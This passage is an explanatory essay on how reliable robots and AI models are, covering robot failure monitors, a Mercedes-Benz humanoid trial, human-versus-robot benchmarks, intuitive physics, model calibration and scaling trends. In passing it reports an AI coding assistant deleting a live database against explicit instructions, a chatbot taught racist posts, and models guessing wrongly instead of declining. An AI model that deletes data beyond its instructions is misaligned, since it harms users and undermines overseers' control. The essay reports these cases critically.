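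The table uses the same 96% success rate for retries as for first attempts. That is optimistic if the part is lying at an angle the robot can't handle, because it will be at the same angle the second time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes robots that repeat a failing action endlessly, and offers a way to detect this while they are running.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a vision-language-action model's internal signals to warn of a failure before it happens. At the same false-alarm rate, it improved early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier monitor of its type.

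False alarms become more of a nuisance as robots improve. A hypothetical monitor catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm on 5% of successes. If the robot succeeds 96% of the time, the monitor gives 36 correct alarms and 48 false ones per 1,000 parts. If the robot succeeds 99.9% of the time, the monitor gives about one correct alarm and 50 false ones, and a worker who checks every alarm will soon stop checking.

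A robot also has to know when a step is complete. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its planning model identified the right moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a cup fills in five seconds, an error of that size is nearly a fifth of the cup.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. A planning model kept track of the job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports a 96% success rate but says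 the companies did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

Readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 96% without knowing the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99.9%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be roughly 95% to 97%.

The unit also matters. If the 96% refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, about 66% of containers would be completely right. If it refers to whole containers of ten, the robot would get about 99.6% of brackets right, which is a tenth of the error rate.

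Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had markedly improved performance, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A small drop would be good news because many robots do badly when their surroundings change, but the report doesn't give the size of the drop.

Moving rigid brackets between known containers is also one of the easier jobs for a robot. DeepMind, which made the model, ran its own tests on other tasks and compared the results with those of an earlier model. Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and placing it on a table, and from 0% to only 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

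The gap between the robot's 96% and human performance may be wider than it looks. The HEART method described earlier gives a starting error rate of two in 100 for a person doing a routine task quickly, but that includes errors the person may correct a moment later, while the robot's 96% may already include its successful retries. A fair comparison would count how many wrong brackets reach the line when Mercedes-Benz's own workers fill the containers.

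### Language models in charge of a body

Outside testers have produced more detailed results, though mostly in simulation or a laboratory. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

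The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's results varied greatly between tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Like every other model, it also walked to its goal in every episode without moving a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six.

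Two of those six were ordinary housework, and every model did poorly on both. In 90 dishwasher episodes, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. No model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. Even the perfect scores are limited evidence of reliability, because ten successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about one in four.

A simulator gives every model the same conditions, but it can't reproduce all the problems that real cameras, delays and surfaces cause. Ember-0, a test from the robot infrastructure company XDOF, uses a real two-armed robot. The robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times, and people mark every fumbled grasp and collision. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, or about 198 successes in 480 attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model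 to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by earlier models. Success rates still fall sharply for tasks that involve complicated contact, tools or soft materials.

These robots are also slow and expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, another test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten. Including failed attempts, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees, or about three minutes and $12 per attempt. A more reliable model would therefore need much less time and money per finished task, even if it moved no faster.

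### Long runs and new homes

Amin and colleagues addressed the weakness of imitation by letting robots practise. A robot attempts the task, and people record whether it succeeded and sometimes take over to correct it. A second network learns from these records to predict how far the robot is from finishing, so the predicted distance increases when the robot drops something. The researchers use these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected. They then train the VLA on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, and set the label to "better" when the robot is put to use.

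On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. That is a large practical gain, but halving a failure rate adds only 0.3 nines of reliability.

The company also reports that the robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a real factory. These runs are more informative than short demonstrations, because a robot that jammed every ten minutes would be very unlikely to complete them. By the rule of three, though, two hours without an interruption are still consistent with an average of one every 40 minutes. The company also chose which runs to report. And two hours in one new home provide little information about how the robots would do in another, where the lighting may differ or a pet may get in the way.

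Results from other robots suggest that modest changes to a robot's surroundings can make it fail much more often. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which the success rate of vision-language-action models (VLAs) fell from 95% to below 30% after such changes.

### People and robots at the same bench

PhAIL, the test that Arkhangelskiy's paper is based on, provides the closest equivalent to Waymo's human benchmark. Positronic Robotics, which makes robot software but none of the models in the test, launched it in March 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). A robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one container to another, with a limit of 30 seconds per item. The person running the test doesn't know which model is in control. People did the same task both by hand and by operating the robot remotely.

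| | Items per hour | Share of items moved | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| People, operating the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

The row for people operating the robot separates the limits of the robot's body from those of its neural network. Working by hand, people were about 21 times as fast as the best model. Controlling the same arm and gripper remotely, through the same cameras, they were about five times as fast. The difference between those results, a factor of about four, comes from the robot's body and the awkwardness of remote control, which a better network alone might not remove. On Arkhangelskiy's own measure, which adds a time penalty for lost items, the remote operators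 outperformed the best model by a factor of about seven.

The operators' perfect completion is also the more important result for reliability. They left nothing behind, with no more sense of touch than the robot's equipment gave them, so the arm and gripper were good enough for the job. Most of the failures must therefore come from how the models used the equipment.

The robots also depended on details that people would ignore. When the testers put the outside camera on the far side, so that one container hid the other from view, GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points. π0.5 was affected much less.

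PhAIL tested only four models on one task, and all four are older than the systems in the November 2026 results. The newest models may do far better, so PhAIL is more useful for its method and its human standard than as a measure of current robots.

A comparison as good as the one for cars would combine PhAIL's human standard with the working conditions of the Mercedes-Benz trial. For both workers and robots, the factory would count every bracket, every wrong or dropped part and every time someone stepped in, and let outsiders check the records. This would take far less time than it did for cars, because a robot can attempt its task thousands of times a week. If workers make one lasting error in 1,000 brackets, about 3,000 brackets without one would show that the robot is at least as reliable. At 30 seconds per bracket, that would take 25 hours. Showing that a humanoid is no more likely than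 a human worker to injure someone would take much longer, because serious injuries are rare and an hour of sorting brackets provides little evidence about what happens when someone reaches into the same bin.

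## Finding what people have that the machine may lack

People operating the PhAIL robot remotely far outperformed neural networks controlling the same equipment, so the difference must come from how people decide what to do. Researchers have proposed many explanations, and five have been studied enough to evaluate: people simulate scenes in their heads, know something about objects from infancy, learn by acting, notice when they are unsure, and keep learning from their mistakes.

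People also get tired, but nobody thinks a robot must get tired to be reliable. A human feature that machines lack matters for reliability only if it prevents failures in people, adding it to a machine prevents the machine's failures, and no simpler change would work as well.

### Simulating a scene

According to the best-known theory of physical judgement, people predict what objects will do by running a rough mental simulation. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, compared it to a physics engine, the software that makes objects fall and collide in a video game. The mental engine starts with an approximate three-dimensional model of the scene, calculates where everything will be a moment later, and repeats that step many times. People can't see exactly where each object is, so the engine runs several times with slightly different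 starting positions and small random pushes. A tower looks unstable if many of its blocks fall in these runs.

Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate whether each would fall. The simulation matched their average ratings best, with a correlation of 0.92, when it misplaced blocks by about a fifth of their width and added pushes as weak as a light tap. With exact positions and no pushes, the correlation was only 0.64. One delicately balanced tower stayed standing in the exact simulation, but people rated it among the least stable, and the noisy simulation also predicted that it would fall. Shared mistakes like this are better evidence for the theory than shared right answers, because any good method would produce right answers.

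People were right about only 66% of the towers, and neural networks soon did better than people at a similar task. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) trained image-recognition networks on 200,000 pictures of four-block piles, then tested them on piles of other heights. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
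|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 51.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Noisy simulation | 72.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

The network was far better than people at the task it had practised, but no better than chance when the pile had one block fewer. In the main experiment, people recognised 93% of the unstable piles but only 38% of the stable ones, and the simulation was also biased towards predicting a fall. This bias lowers people's accuracy, but it is the safer error, because someone who wrongly expects a stack of plates to fall will steady it.

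Brain scans show a similar contrast. Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, tested whether a classifier could tell stable from unstable scenes using the internal signals of an image-recognition network. It was right about 75% of the time on pictures of objects and 71% on pictures of people, but close to chance when they trained it on one kind of picture and tested it on the other. In human volunteers, the visual areas that recognise objects did no better, but areas towards the front and top of the brain carried a stability signal that worked for both. These areas were also more active for unstable scenes, as expected if the brain has more movement to simulate. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, found that areas linked to physical judgement represent an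 object's mass similarly across different situations.

In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in the brains of two paralysed people, with data on individual cells from one of them. Cells that responded more strongly during physical judgements about towers also tended to respond to videos of physical events. About 400 milliseconds before a moving object reached another, the cells' activity showed whether the two would collide, and a decoder trained on rolling objects also worked on thrown ones. The same group of cells carried information about which hand action the person intended. This is good evidence that the brain links physical prediction to action, but weaker evidence that it simulates physical events, since it could predict a collision less than half a second ahead by extending the object's path.

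### Errors that a simulation shouldn't make

Some human errors are hard to reconcile with the theory. Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) showed 60 people short clips in which a ball dropped towards a hole while a cannonball crossed its path. On average, people gave the ball a 37% chance of landing on the grass, but a 45% chance of being hit by the cannonball and then landing on the grass. The second event can't be more likely than the first, yet on average nearly three-quarters of the participants made this error. Someone who ran simulations and counted the outcomes would never make it, because every run in which the ball was hit and then landed on the grass would also count as a landing on the grass.

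In reply, *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* proposes that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. When asked about the ball alone, they may leave out the cannonball, so the ball drops into the hole in their simulation. Mentioning the cannonball puts it back into the simulation, where it knocks the ball onto the grass. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, describe a similar model. It adds an object only when the simulation so far makes that object's location relevant, and it still predicts well while tracking few objects.

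These revisions fit the data but make the theory harder to refute, because a simulation that is noisy, partial and mixed with rules of thumb could produce almost any error. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* also points out that people overestimate how much an object's mass affects how fast it falls, even when they can handle the real objects. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a separate mental capacity for physical problems, but acknowledges that they could solve these problems with sufficiently general rules instead of simulation.

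### Giving a machine a simulator

Engineers can try simulation in a machine without first settling what people do. In *Asking the World*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) connected Google's vision-language model Gemini 3 Flash to a physics simulator. The model outlines and tracks the objects in a video and decides how to represent each one, for example as a rigid or a soft body. To estimate hidden physical properties, the system runs the simulation with many values, keeps those whose results look most like the video, and tries new values near them. To answer a question such as what would have happened without the brown billiard ball, the model deletes the ball and runs the simulation again.

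| Videos | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash with the simulator | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding objects (CLEVRER) | 34.3% | 80.8% | 67.2% |
| Fluids, cloth and other materials (ContPhy) | 42.5% | 70.6% | 67.0% |
| Real scenes | 33.3% | 71.7% | 43.3% |

Gemini improved a lot on all three. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less fair, because GPT-5.5 received eight still frames from each video while Gemini received the whole video. There were also only 60 real scenes, so 71.7% means 43 correct answers. GPT-5.5 had no simulator and still beat plain Gemini by 33 points on the collisions, so a stronger model can make up much of the difference without one.

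Simulation is more accurate than reasoning in words on some physical questions but less accurate on others. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation by a video generator with step-by-step reasoning in words. On questions about what a fluid would have done if something had been different, simulation was 10 points more accurate with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 points more accurate with a small model. On questions about a bouncing ball's properties, reasoning in words was 27 points better. A small network that chose a method for each question did best on average.

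A simulator also has to be reliable itself. PAN 2, which Chen, Deng and colleagues released in November (*PAN 2*, 2026), is a world model in which a language model describes what will happen next and a video generator shows it. It carried out 75.1% of the steps in its test plans correctly but only 34.0% of the plans from start to finish, and none of the other five models tested completed more. On plans like these, an agent that relied on PAN 2 would have a partly wrong simulation about two-thirds of the time.

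Evidence that machines may not need a physics engine comes from the internal workings of video models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read physical information from each layer of V-JEPA 2 and a similar model. Starting about a third of the way through the layers, the probes could distinguish possible from impossible videos with 85% to 95% accuracy. A physics engine would store an object's direction of movement once and reuse it in every judgement. In these models, the signals for direction barely overlapped with the signals for whether an event was possible, so the models seem to work without a shared set of physical variables.

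But those results are for the simple scenes of the first IntPhys test, and V-JEPA 2 does little better than guessing on IntPhys 2. On Physion, it fell well behind people on dominoes, where a step-by-step simulation should help most. A network can clearly handle simple scenes without an engine, but we don't yet know whether it can handle long chains of events as reliably.

### Knowing about objects from the start

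Babies expect objects to behave in certain ways long before anyone can teach them to. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge towards a box. The babies looked longer when the screen passed through the space where the box should have been than when it stopped at the box. Some psychologists have argued that the babies just preferred the larger movement. Chicks provide cleaner evidence, because researchers can control everything a chick sees from hatching. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that chicks which had never seen one object hide another still looked for a missing object behind a screen large enough to conceal it.

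*Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) describes this early knowledge as rich but also incomplete and inaccurate, and as developing in important ways over the first years of life.

Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind tried to build such a start into a network in 2022. Their model, PLATO, received each video frame already divided into objects. It compressed every object into a short code and predicted how each code would change, taking the other objects into account. After training on computer-made videos of ordinary events, it made larger prediction errors on impossible events than on possible ones in tests of five principles, including solidity and continued existence. As little as 28 hours of video was enough to produce this difference. A comparison model trained on the same videos without the division into objects showed little or no such difference.

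PLATO had a large advantage over a baby, because the researchers gave it the outlines of the objects. Later systems had less of this help. SlotFormer, which Ziyi Wu and colleagues published in 2023, finds the objects itself and predicts their movement. In 2026 Heejeong Nam and colleagues also hid whole objects during training, so that their network had to infer each hidden object from the behaviour of the others. Hiding objects raised the network's accuracy on questions about altered events by about 20 percentage points.

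Yet V-JEPA scored 98% on the first IntPhys test without any division into objects, which is strong evidence that a network can learn the basics without having one built in. Joseph and colleagues also found that they could read a ball's direction from many parts of the video model's representation, not just the part showing the ball. The advantage of built-in objects may be that the network needs less data, since V-JEPA learned from far more than 28 hours of video.

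People may also represent objects differently from the way machines do. Preliminary results in *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) suggest that people make physical predictions using a shape somewhere between an object's exact outline and that of a rubber band stretched around it. Most software for finding objects aims for pixel-accurate outlines, a level of detail that people seem to ignore when they predict movement.

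### Learning by acting

In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens later placed their paws correctly when lowered towards a surface and avoided a steep drop, while the passengers did not. Amy Needham and colleagues found in 2002 that three-month-old babies who had practised picking up toys with sticky mittens explored other objects more afterwards. Moving and handling things helps, but it can't be the source of everything babies know, because they have some expectations about objects before they can grasp things well.

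Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested the idea on an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model received a picture of a tower whose top block was off-centre and proposed how far to move the block. Each answer scored up to 20 points, depending on how close the block came to the ideal position and whether the tower would stand. After 10,000 training steps, the model averaged 19.999 points. Another copy, trained on examples of correct answers instead of by trial and error, averaged 20.

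The researchers then put the misplaced block on the floor beside the tower, so the model still had to choose how far to move it sideways, but over longer distances. The copy that learned by trial and error scored −0.15, and the one that learned from examples scored −0.26. Practice at moving the top block helped somewhat with judging whether a tower was stable. On that task, the trial-and-error copy scored 0.79 and the other scored 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. (The paper's text gives 0.62 for both, which conflicts with its results table.) On photographs of real towers, every version did worse than people.

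The model acted only in a limited sense, since it made one move, received a number, and never saw the tower fall. The researchers also tried a version in which it saw the results of two earlier moves, but its skill at that task didn't carry over to the original one. A child at play can push something, watch and feel what happens, and try again thousands of times. The experiment is good evidence that brief trial and error won't give a small model general physical intuition, but it doesn't test whether years of varied experience would.

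Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. This gave the model the children's visual input but not their experience of acting. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing, while people scored 96% on the full test. The researchers suggest that models may need to learn from an agent's own movements as well as from video.

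Their result doesn't show that seeing isn't enough, because the model was trained on so little video. The children wore the cameras for about two hours a week, perhaps 2% of their waking time. V-JEPA 2, trained on nearly 3,700 times as much video, scored only 52%. When every model scores close to chance, the test can't show which kind of training is better.

Physical Intelligence's robots improved markedly with practice and correction, which is more direct evidence that acting helps. As with the block towers, though, it is unclear how much will carry over to other tasks.

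### Knowing when to hold back

People often notice their own mistakes quickly. In fast key-pressing tasks, they slow down after an error, as Patrick Rabbitt reported in 1966, and electrodes on the scalp pick up a distinctive signal within about a tenth of a second of the wrong press. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump showed in 2010 that some of this error detection happens outside awareness. As skilled typists worked, they secretly corrected some errors on the screen and inserted others that the typists hadn't made. The typists tended to accept whatever appeared as their own work, but their fingers slowed only after errors they had actually made.

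This monitoring is useful but far from perfect, as the cockpit audits of airline crews showed. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1977 that when people gave odds of a thousand to one that they were right, they were wrong far more often than once in a thousand.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures whether language models hold back when they don't know something. A model may decline to answer, and the firm calculates how often it gives a wrong answer instead:

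guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

According to the firm's reports of October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are recent models from leading companies, so neural networks don't have to guess this often.

The guessing rate doesn't measure how many questions a model answers correctly, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 500 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives 177 wrong answers, which is 20% of all the answers it gives, and the second gives 20, or about 4%. Someone who can check every answer might prefer the first model because it gets more questions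 right, but someone who has to act on the answers unchecked should prefer the second.

### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, explains the incentive to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about somebody's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it. Across 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about three right and 997 wrong, and still rank above one that always answers "I don't know". Training that uses the same scoring pushes a model towards guessing.

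A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns zero, a model with probability p of being right expects

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. That is more than zero only when p > c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three, it needs to be more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 99, more than 99% sure. A developer can therefore set the penalty to suit the job, provided that the model's estimates of its own chances are accurate.

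There is evidence that models can judge their chances of being right better than their answers suggest. OpenAI's 2023 report compared GPT-4 before and after the training that made it a helpful assistant. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate grew from less than one percentage point to about seven, so the training had damaged an ability the model already had.

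Stopping when uncertain causes more problems in the physical world. A chatbot can decline a question, but a car can't safely stop halfway across a junction, and a robot that stops whenever it is uncertain will hold up the production line. Uncertainty also has to affect what the machine does next. Waymo's cars hesitated at the school bus in Austin and before floodwater but then drove on, so detecting uncertainty better would have helped only if it had also kept them from continuing.

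### Learning that lasts

Henry Molaison's case shows how much people depend on lasting memory. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still reason and hold a conversation, and his intelligence was above average, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events and needed care for the rest of his life. Ordinary learning also makes people safer. Daniel Mayhew and colleagues found in 2003 that new drivers' crash rates fell by around two-fifths over their first seven months on the road.

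A typical language model has a similar gap after release. It can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, because the correction is part of the text it receives, but its parameters stay the same. Developers partly fill the gap with notes that the model writes and rereads later. Notes only work if the model finds the right one and acts on it, and a model can fail to follow even explicit instructions, as the Replit assistant did when it deleted a live database.

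Changing the parameters is harder, because new learning can overwrite old learning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number and then forgot how while learning to add two. Modern models can also forget this way. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used correct examples to teach a model one block task and then another, its performance on the first task quickly fell. A copy that learned by trial and error kept both skills, and so did one that practised the two tasks together. This side experiment used only one model, but it suggests that trial and error may do more to preserve old skills than to create general ones.

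Other researchers limit which parameters can change. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large store of memory slots and updated only the few that a new fact activated unusually strongly. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on older questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they retrained all the parameters and by 71% when they used a common method that adds a small set of new ones. The same year, Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material and learn from it. This raised its score on questions about newly read passages from 33.5% to 47%, but the model lost earlier knowledge as the updates accumulated.

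At least one company already uses this kind of learning in a product. In September 2025 the software company Cursor described how it retrains its code-completion model several times a day on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model is rewarded for accepted suggestions, penalized for rejected ones, and neither rewarded nor penalized for making no suggestion, so it learns when to hold back. It now makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them 28% more often. This works well partly because a bad suggestion does little harm and programmers accept or reject it within seconds, whereas a surgeon's mistake may take weeks to appear.

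A machine may not need to learn on the job if its developers can correct its mistakes. When one car in a fleet makes a mistake, engineers can correct every car at once, while a human driver's lesson helps only that driver. Waymo's school-bus fix shows that such corrections can be incomplete. But a system that learns continuously can learn bad behavior. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it to post racist messages within a day of its release. Such a system is also hard to certify because it keeps changing.

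### Missing or unused?

A machine may fail because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. An evaluator needs to know which, because the repairs are different. Human failures can be ambiguous in the same way. Neil Berthier and colleagues reported in 2000 that most two-year-olds couldn't find a ball that had rolled behind a screen with doors and stopped at a wall. Yet even babies look longer when a ball seems to pass through a wall, so the toddlers may well have expected the ball to stop but been unable to use that expectation to choose the right door.

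One approach is to look for the information inside the model. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that a probe could read a tower's stability from their model before any of the extra training, although the model answered questions about stability poorly. They point out that the probe may simply have picked up the answer from the picture, since a few pixels along the centre line are enough to tell whether the tower is stable. The result may therefore not reflect a skill that the model had but failed to use.

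Two further checks strengthen this evidence. The evaluator can test the probe on a different kind of scene, where a probe that relies on incidental features of the pictures should fail. Pramod and colleagues did this by training on objects and testing on people. The evaluator can also disrupt the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. When Joseph and colleagues interfered with the parts of V-JEPA 2 that process movement over short distances and times, its physical judgements became much worse, but its ability to classify still images hardly changed. This shows that the model uses those parts for physical judgements, which a probe alone can't show.

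Changing the request takes less work and is possible even with models whose internals are secret. If a model fails during a task but succeeds when asked directly about the relevant fact, as often happened with SaliTrap, it probably has the knowledge. A little training can also reveal hidden knowledge. An older model that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had trained to reposition blocks judged stability poorly at first, but it learned to judge it well in fewer steps than an untrained copy. Some of what it had learned from repositioning blocks therefore helped it judge stability, even though its first answers did not show this.

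Of the five features, knowing when to hold back has the strongest evidence that it would make machines more reliable. Current models differ enormously in how well they do this, the scoring rules explain why many of them guess, and fewer wrong guesses mean fewer failures. Models also appear to largely have this ability but not use it. There is good evidence that simulation helps with questions about what would happen if something changed, although stronger models can answer many of these without it.

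Lasting learning is the most obvious ability that most released models lack, but nobody has measured how many of their failures it would prevent. There is strong evidence that people benefit from early knowledge of objects and from acting on the world, but the evidence that machines must acquire physical understanding in the same way is weak, because video models have learned some of it by watching and the experiments with acting have so far been small.

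## Estimating how far scale will close the gap

Developers may not have to copy any of these human features. Neural networks have improved for over a decade partly because developers made them larger and trained them on more data, and many developers expect further scaling to reduce the remaining failures. Scale means the computation, data and parameters that go into training a model, or the computation it uses when it runs. Estimating the effect of further scaling requires knowing how quickly failures have fallen as scale grew, and whether anything will stop them falling.

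### The cost of a nine

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how a model's error changes with scale. The usual form is a power law:

error = k × C^(−a)

Here C is the amount of computation, k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how steeply error falls as computation grows. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting error to a tenth, so C^(−a) has to fall tenfold, which takes 10^(1/a) times as much computation.

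| Exponent | Fall in error from doubling computation | Computation for one more nine | Years per nine if computation grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 10 billion times | 14 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 100,000 times | 7 |
| 0.3 | 19% | about 2,000 times | 5 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 100 times | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 1.4 |

The largest training runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace holds, each additional nine of reliability will take the same time as the last, which is one way Karpathy's rule of thumb about equal work per nine could come true. If growth slows, the later nines will arrive more slowly or not at all.

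Most published scaling laws can't be used directly in this table, because they predict a language model's loss, and there is no general formula for converting loss to failure rate. Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of about 0.05 for loss against computation, which would make a tenfold cut in loss impractical. A cut that large isn't needed, though, because small falls in loss have often come with large gains in the share of problems a model solves.

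Marcus Hutter published a toy model in 2021 that shows how a power law can arise. The system in the model learns each situation the first time it sees it and errs only on situations it has never seen. If a few situations are common and endlessly many others are rare, error falls as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below one. Each additional nine of reliability then takes more than ten times as much data as the last, because the situations left to learn keep getting rarer. A system that worked out why drivers stop for school buses, and so stopped for a kind of bus it had never seen, would do better than the model predicts.

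### Why the curves bend

Some error doesn't respond to scale. If 1% of a test's items are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, error can't fall below about 1%, and the formula needs an extra term:

error = floor + k × C^(−a)

Suppose the scaling exponent a is 0.3 and the error rate is now 10%. Without a floor, reducing it to 2% takes about 210 times as much computation. With a floor of 1%, the part that scale can remove has to shrink from 9% to 1%, which takes about 1,500 times as much. On a graph, scaling would seem to be losing its effect because of faults in the test.

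Performance can also improve faster than a fitted curve predicts when developers change the method. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the big language models of the time were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on about four times as much text. It used the same amount of computation and did better on most tests. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed the same year that choosing training examples carefully can make error fall faster than a power law. A forecast from a fitted curve assumes that the method stays the same, but methods in this field change often.

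### The length of task a model can finish

METR's measurements are the best evidence that progress has been fast and steady. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

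*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the earlier paper that introduced the measure, attributes gains in the horizon mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes is relevant to matching human reliability because much of that reliability comes from correcting errors.

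The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are possible because METR (2026), in its January update, had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

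Equal multiples of task length also aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early doublings therefore required little improvement in the models. The leading models had passed that range by early 2025 and the trend hasn't slowed since, which is a reason to take the later doublings more seriously.

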